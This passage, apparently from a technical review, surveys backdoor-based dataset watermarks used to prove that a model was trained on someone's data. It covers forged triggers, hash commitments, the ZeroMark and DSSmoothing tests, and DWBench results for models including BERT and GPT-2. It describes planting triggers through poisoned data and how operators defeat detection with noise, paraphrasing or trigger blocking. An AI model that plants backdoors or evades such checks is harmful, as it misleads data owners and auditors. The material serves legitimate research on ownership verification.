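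The paper also proves that a test based only on a model's responses cannot distinguish two triggers with the same effect. This follows almost directly from the definition of "the same effect". The experiments are more informative because they show that a developer can find a second trigger with the same effect in only 500 training steps.

But a forged trigger doesn't explain why the model responds to the owner's trigger. If the owner marks 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, the published dataset contains 5,000 images with the owner's trigger and none with the forged one. An accused developer would have to account for that, perhaps by producing a rival dataset and claiming it came first. The forgery also works less well if the filter's accuracy falls below about 80%. The experiments did not include datasets with several marks.

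### Committing to a trigger before release

An owner can prepare for a dispute about who came first by committing to a trigger in advance, much as Adi and colleagues do for marked models. Before releasing the data, the owner computes a cryptographic hash of a file that contains the trigger, the target label and a random number. The hash is a short code that anyone with the file can recompute but that doesn't reveal the file's contents. The owner then records the hash with a trusted timestamping service or on a public blockchain. In a dispute, the owner reveals the file, and anyone can check it against the record. A developer who forges a trigger after the accusation cannot produce an equally early record for it.

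*Forging the Unforgeable* recommends this, but says that cost and complexity mean dataset owners seldom do it. The cost need not be high, since a typical hash is only 32 bytes, regardless of the dataset's size.

The owner should also commit to the margin, the number of queries and the way of choosing test images, and disclose how many triggers they registered. Someone who privately registers 100 triggers and reveals only the one that works has made 100 attempts. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

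1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A timestamp shows when someone chose a trigger, but not that they own the data. The person who republished CIFAR-10 could have registered their trigger first. A timestamp also doesn't stop independent models from responding to the trigger. When the owner opens the file to prove the commitment, they reveal the trigger to the accused.

### Testing without revealing the trigger

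Even without a dispute, an ordinary test reveals the trigger to the suspect model's operator, who can then block it or train the model to ignore it. The owner may therefore get only one useful test from each watermark.

*ZeroMark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the trigger out of the queries. It uses the decision boundary, the set of inputs where a model switches from one label to another. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger is a short way to reach the target class, so the direction that most increases the target's score at the boundary tends to point partly along the trigger. The owner can measure that direction using ordinary images and compare it with the trigger in private.

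The test has three steps and needs only the model's labels:

1. Start with ordinary images and search for nearby points on the boundary of the target class. Do the same for other classes.
2. At each boundary point *x\**, add many small random changes *εᵢ* and observe which side of the boundary each one lands on. Estimate the direction as

   g ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ φ(x\* + σεᵢ) εᵢ

   where φ is positive on the target's side and negative on the other, σ sets the size of the changes, and *N* is their number.
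3. Compute the cosine similarity between *g* and the secret trigger, and subtract the average similarity for random patterns in the same position. Use a t-test to check whether the highest scores for the target class exceed those for other classes by more than a margin.

The test uses only the highest scores because most directions are too noisy to be useful. In an experiment with a BadNets mark, about 74% of the target-class scores overlapped with those of other classes. If each score has an independent 26% chance of standing out, at least one of the scores from ten boundary points will stand out 95% of the time.

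The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between the highest similarities for the target class and those for other classes. The comparison models were either unmarked or carried a different mark, and the table shows the larger of their two gaps.

| Mark | Gap in comparison models | Gap in marked model | P-value for marked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.013 | 0.081 | 10⁻⁴⁵ |
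| Blended | 0.013 | 0.350 | 10⁻⁶⁷ |
| WaNet | 0.028 | 0.102 | 10⁻⁵³ |
| Domain watermark | 0.023 | 0.071 | 10⁻¹² |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the p-values for marked models were 10⁻⁴⁹ or less. Comparison models had p-values of at least 0.74 on both datasets.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the similarity approaches 1 as the search for the boundary continues, but only as the number of marked examples goes to infinity. In practice, the highest similarities on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.10 for BadNets and 0.37 for Blended, so the measured direction only weakly resembles the trigger.

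ZeroMark measures how much its queries reveal by their mutual information with triggered images, which is how much an observer can learn about one from the other. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this was 18.1 for ZeroMark's queries, compared with 64.3 for ordinary triggered queries and 15.9 for clean images. The paper does not prove that an operator cannot recover the trigger. The operator has the queries and the model, so they can estimate the same directions as the owner. A long series of queries close to the boundary might also look suspicious.

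ZeroMark takes about 30 minutes per test on CIFAR-10 and requires a fixed target label, so it can't test for untargeted marks. Guo and colleagues tested it only on images and convolutional networks. ZeroMark also doesn't help settle the question of ownership.

### What certified verification guarantees

An operator can also disrupt a test without knowing the trigger, by slightly altering every input. In *DSSmoothing*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) marked a collection of news articles with the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". Adding a little random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, cut the mark's success rate from 100% to below 40%.

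Certified verification is meant to prove that changes up to a certain size cannot alter the result. It relies on randomised smoothing, in which the tester gives the model many noisy copies of an input and records how often each label appears. If one label is far more common than the others, a small further change cannot displace it as the most common. CertDW did this for images by adding noise to the pixels. The later DSSmoothing method adds noise to the embeddings and shuffles words within small groups.

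If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability *p_A* and the runner-up has *p_B*, the vote is safe against any embedding change smaller than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.03, *p_A* = 0.99 and *p_B* = 0.01, *r* is about 0.07. By comparison, the triggers in the experiments changed the embeddings by about 0.6 or 1.0. There is a similar limit for changes in word order.

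To decide whether a suspect model was trained on the watermarked data, the owner compares its watermark robustness, *W*, with the principal probability, *P*, of many independent models. *W* is the probability that the suspect assigns the target label to a noisy text containing the trigger, calculated separately for each original class and taking the lowest result. *P* measures how strongly an independent model favours any one label on noisy clean texts. The owner accuses the suspect if its *W* exceeds nearly all of the *P* values.

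The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among scores from known cases. With 100 independent models and a 5% significance level, the formula in *DSSmoothing* picks the 95th smallest value of *P*. If an innocent suspect's score were equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it would exceed that cut-off about 6% of the time. But the method first discards the highest values of *P* as outliers. Discarding 20%, as Qiao and colleagues did for film reviews, lowers the cut-off to the 76th value and raises that chance to about 25%. These figures are only a guide, because the owner scores the suspect on *W* and the independent models on *P*, so the false-positive rate has to be measured in experiments.

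The table gives the range of detection rates over two triggers and three noise levels, with the highest false-positive rate for each network.

| Network | News: marked models detected | News: false positives | Film reviews: marked models detected | Film reviews: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90–100% | 14% | 88–94% | 10% |
| OPT-1.3B | 30–84% | 14% | 12–28% | 10% |
| GPT-2 | 18–34% | 10% | 34–60% | 10% |

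Qiao and colleagues call the false positive rate well controlled, but 14% is nearly three times the 5% level they give as an example. When they discarded more outliers, the rate reached 70% on news and 40% on film reviews. The test works well on BERT, but on OPT-1.3B it misses most models trained on the marked film reviews.

The guarantee itself has a stricter condition than the test. For changes to the embeddings, it requires

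W > Φ(r_e/σ) + P\*

where *r_e* is the size of the trigger's change, *P\** is the cut-off and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Φ is at least 0.5 for any *r_e* of zero or more. With two classes, as in the film reviews, *P\** is also at least 0.5, so *W* would have to exceed 1, which no probability can. On the news data, σ was at most 0.03 and *r_e* about 0.6 or more, so Φ is almost exactly 1 and the condition fails again. The detection rates in the table are therefore experimental results that the theorem, as stated, doesn't guarantee.

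To use the method, the owner must also know how the suspect model turns text into embeddings and be able to submit altered embeddings, but an ordinary text service accepts only text. The guarantee covers only small changes to test inputs, and an operator who paraphrases each query before answering it makes a much larger change. The guarantee also doesn't cover distillation or forged triggers.

*Cert-LAS* (2026) extends certified verification to text-to-image models, but for marks that protect the model rather than its training data. The random keys used by Bouaziz and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee against false positives.

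### Several marks and several owners

Most studies test one mark from one owner. Real training sets combine data from many sources, and a dataset may pass through several distributors who each add a mark. *DWBench* tested 25 methods under such conditions, 10 for image classifiers and 15 for text-to-image models. Its main measure is the share of test samples that a method detects at a 5% false-positive rate.

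Adding a second mark can hide the first. On CIFAR-10, with each mark on 1% of the images, a Blended mark had a detection rate of 90.7% when its owner added it after a Sleeper Agent mark, but only 5.9%, barely above the false-positive rate, when its owner added it first. But in nearly a third of the tests on classifiers, a mark was harder to detect when its owner added it second.

When several owners mark their data, the test may detect a mark without showing whose it is. In one experiment, five users marked data with the same method but different triggers. The trained model was then tested with those triggers and with one from a user whose data was not used in training.

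| Method | Type of model | Triggers in the training data | Unused trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Classifier | 92.8% | 2.8% |
| WaNet | Classifier | 96.1% | 8.5% |
| Label-consistent | Classifier | 71.6% | 13.2% |
| Untargeted | Classifier | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| EnTruth (trigger words tied to template pictures) | Text-to-image | 59.6% | 54.7% |
| DwtWM (trigger words tied to a faint pattern) | Text-to-image | 41.7% | 44.7% |

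With the untargeted mark, the outsider would have had almost as strong a case as the people whose data was used. With only one user, the unused trigger scored just 6.9%. The researchers suggest that the model learns what the various triggers have in common and then responds to any similar one. An owner who compares against only unmarked models would miss this problem, so the owner also needs to test models trained on other people's marks.

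When the users chose different methods, the untargeted mark no longer had this problem, but Sleeper Agent did. With five users, its unused trigger scored 34.5%, while the triggers in the training data scored 0.1%.

A mark would be better evidence of who made it if it encoded the owner's identity. Five of the text-to-image methods try this by hiding a string of bits in the training pictures and reading it back from the model's output. Even when every training picture carried the mark, the owner recovered only 50% to 62% of the bits correctly, and guessing would give 50%. Only one of the five methods passed *DWBench*'s verification test.

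Many methods failed at low marking rates even with a single owner. Seven of the ten classifier methods failed every test on CIFAR-10 when 0.1% of the images carried the mark. Blended, Sleeper Agent and the clean-label mark from *Did You Train on My Dataset?* still worked. At 0.01%, or five images, Blended and the clean-label mark passed all five runs and Sleeper Agent passed three. None of the ten text-to-image methods with a yes-or-no mark worked when 2% of the images carried it.

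*DWBench* found no method that was best in every respect. Fixed patterns were generally easier to detect in the trained model but also easier to see in the data. Marks designed by a neural network were better hidden but often gave weaker evidence, and several failed on a vision transformer at a marking rate of 1%. Among text-to-image methods, though, some network-designed marks best survived attempts to clean the generated pictures.
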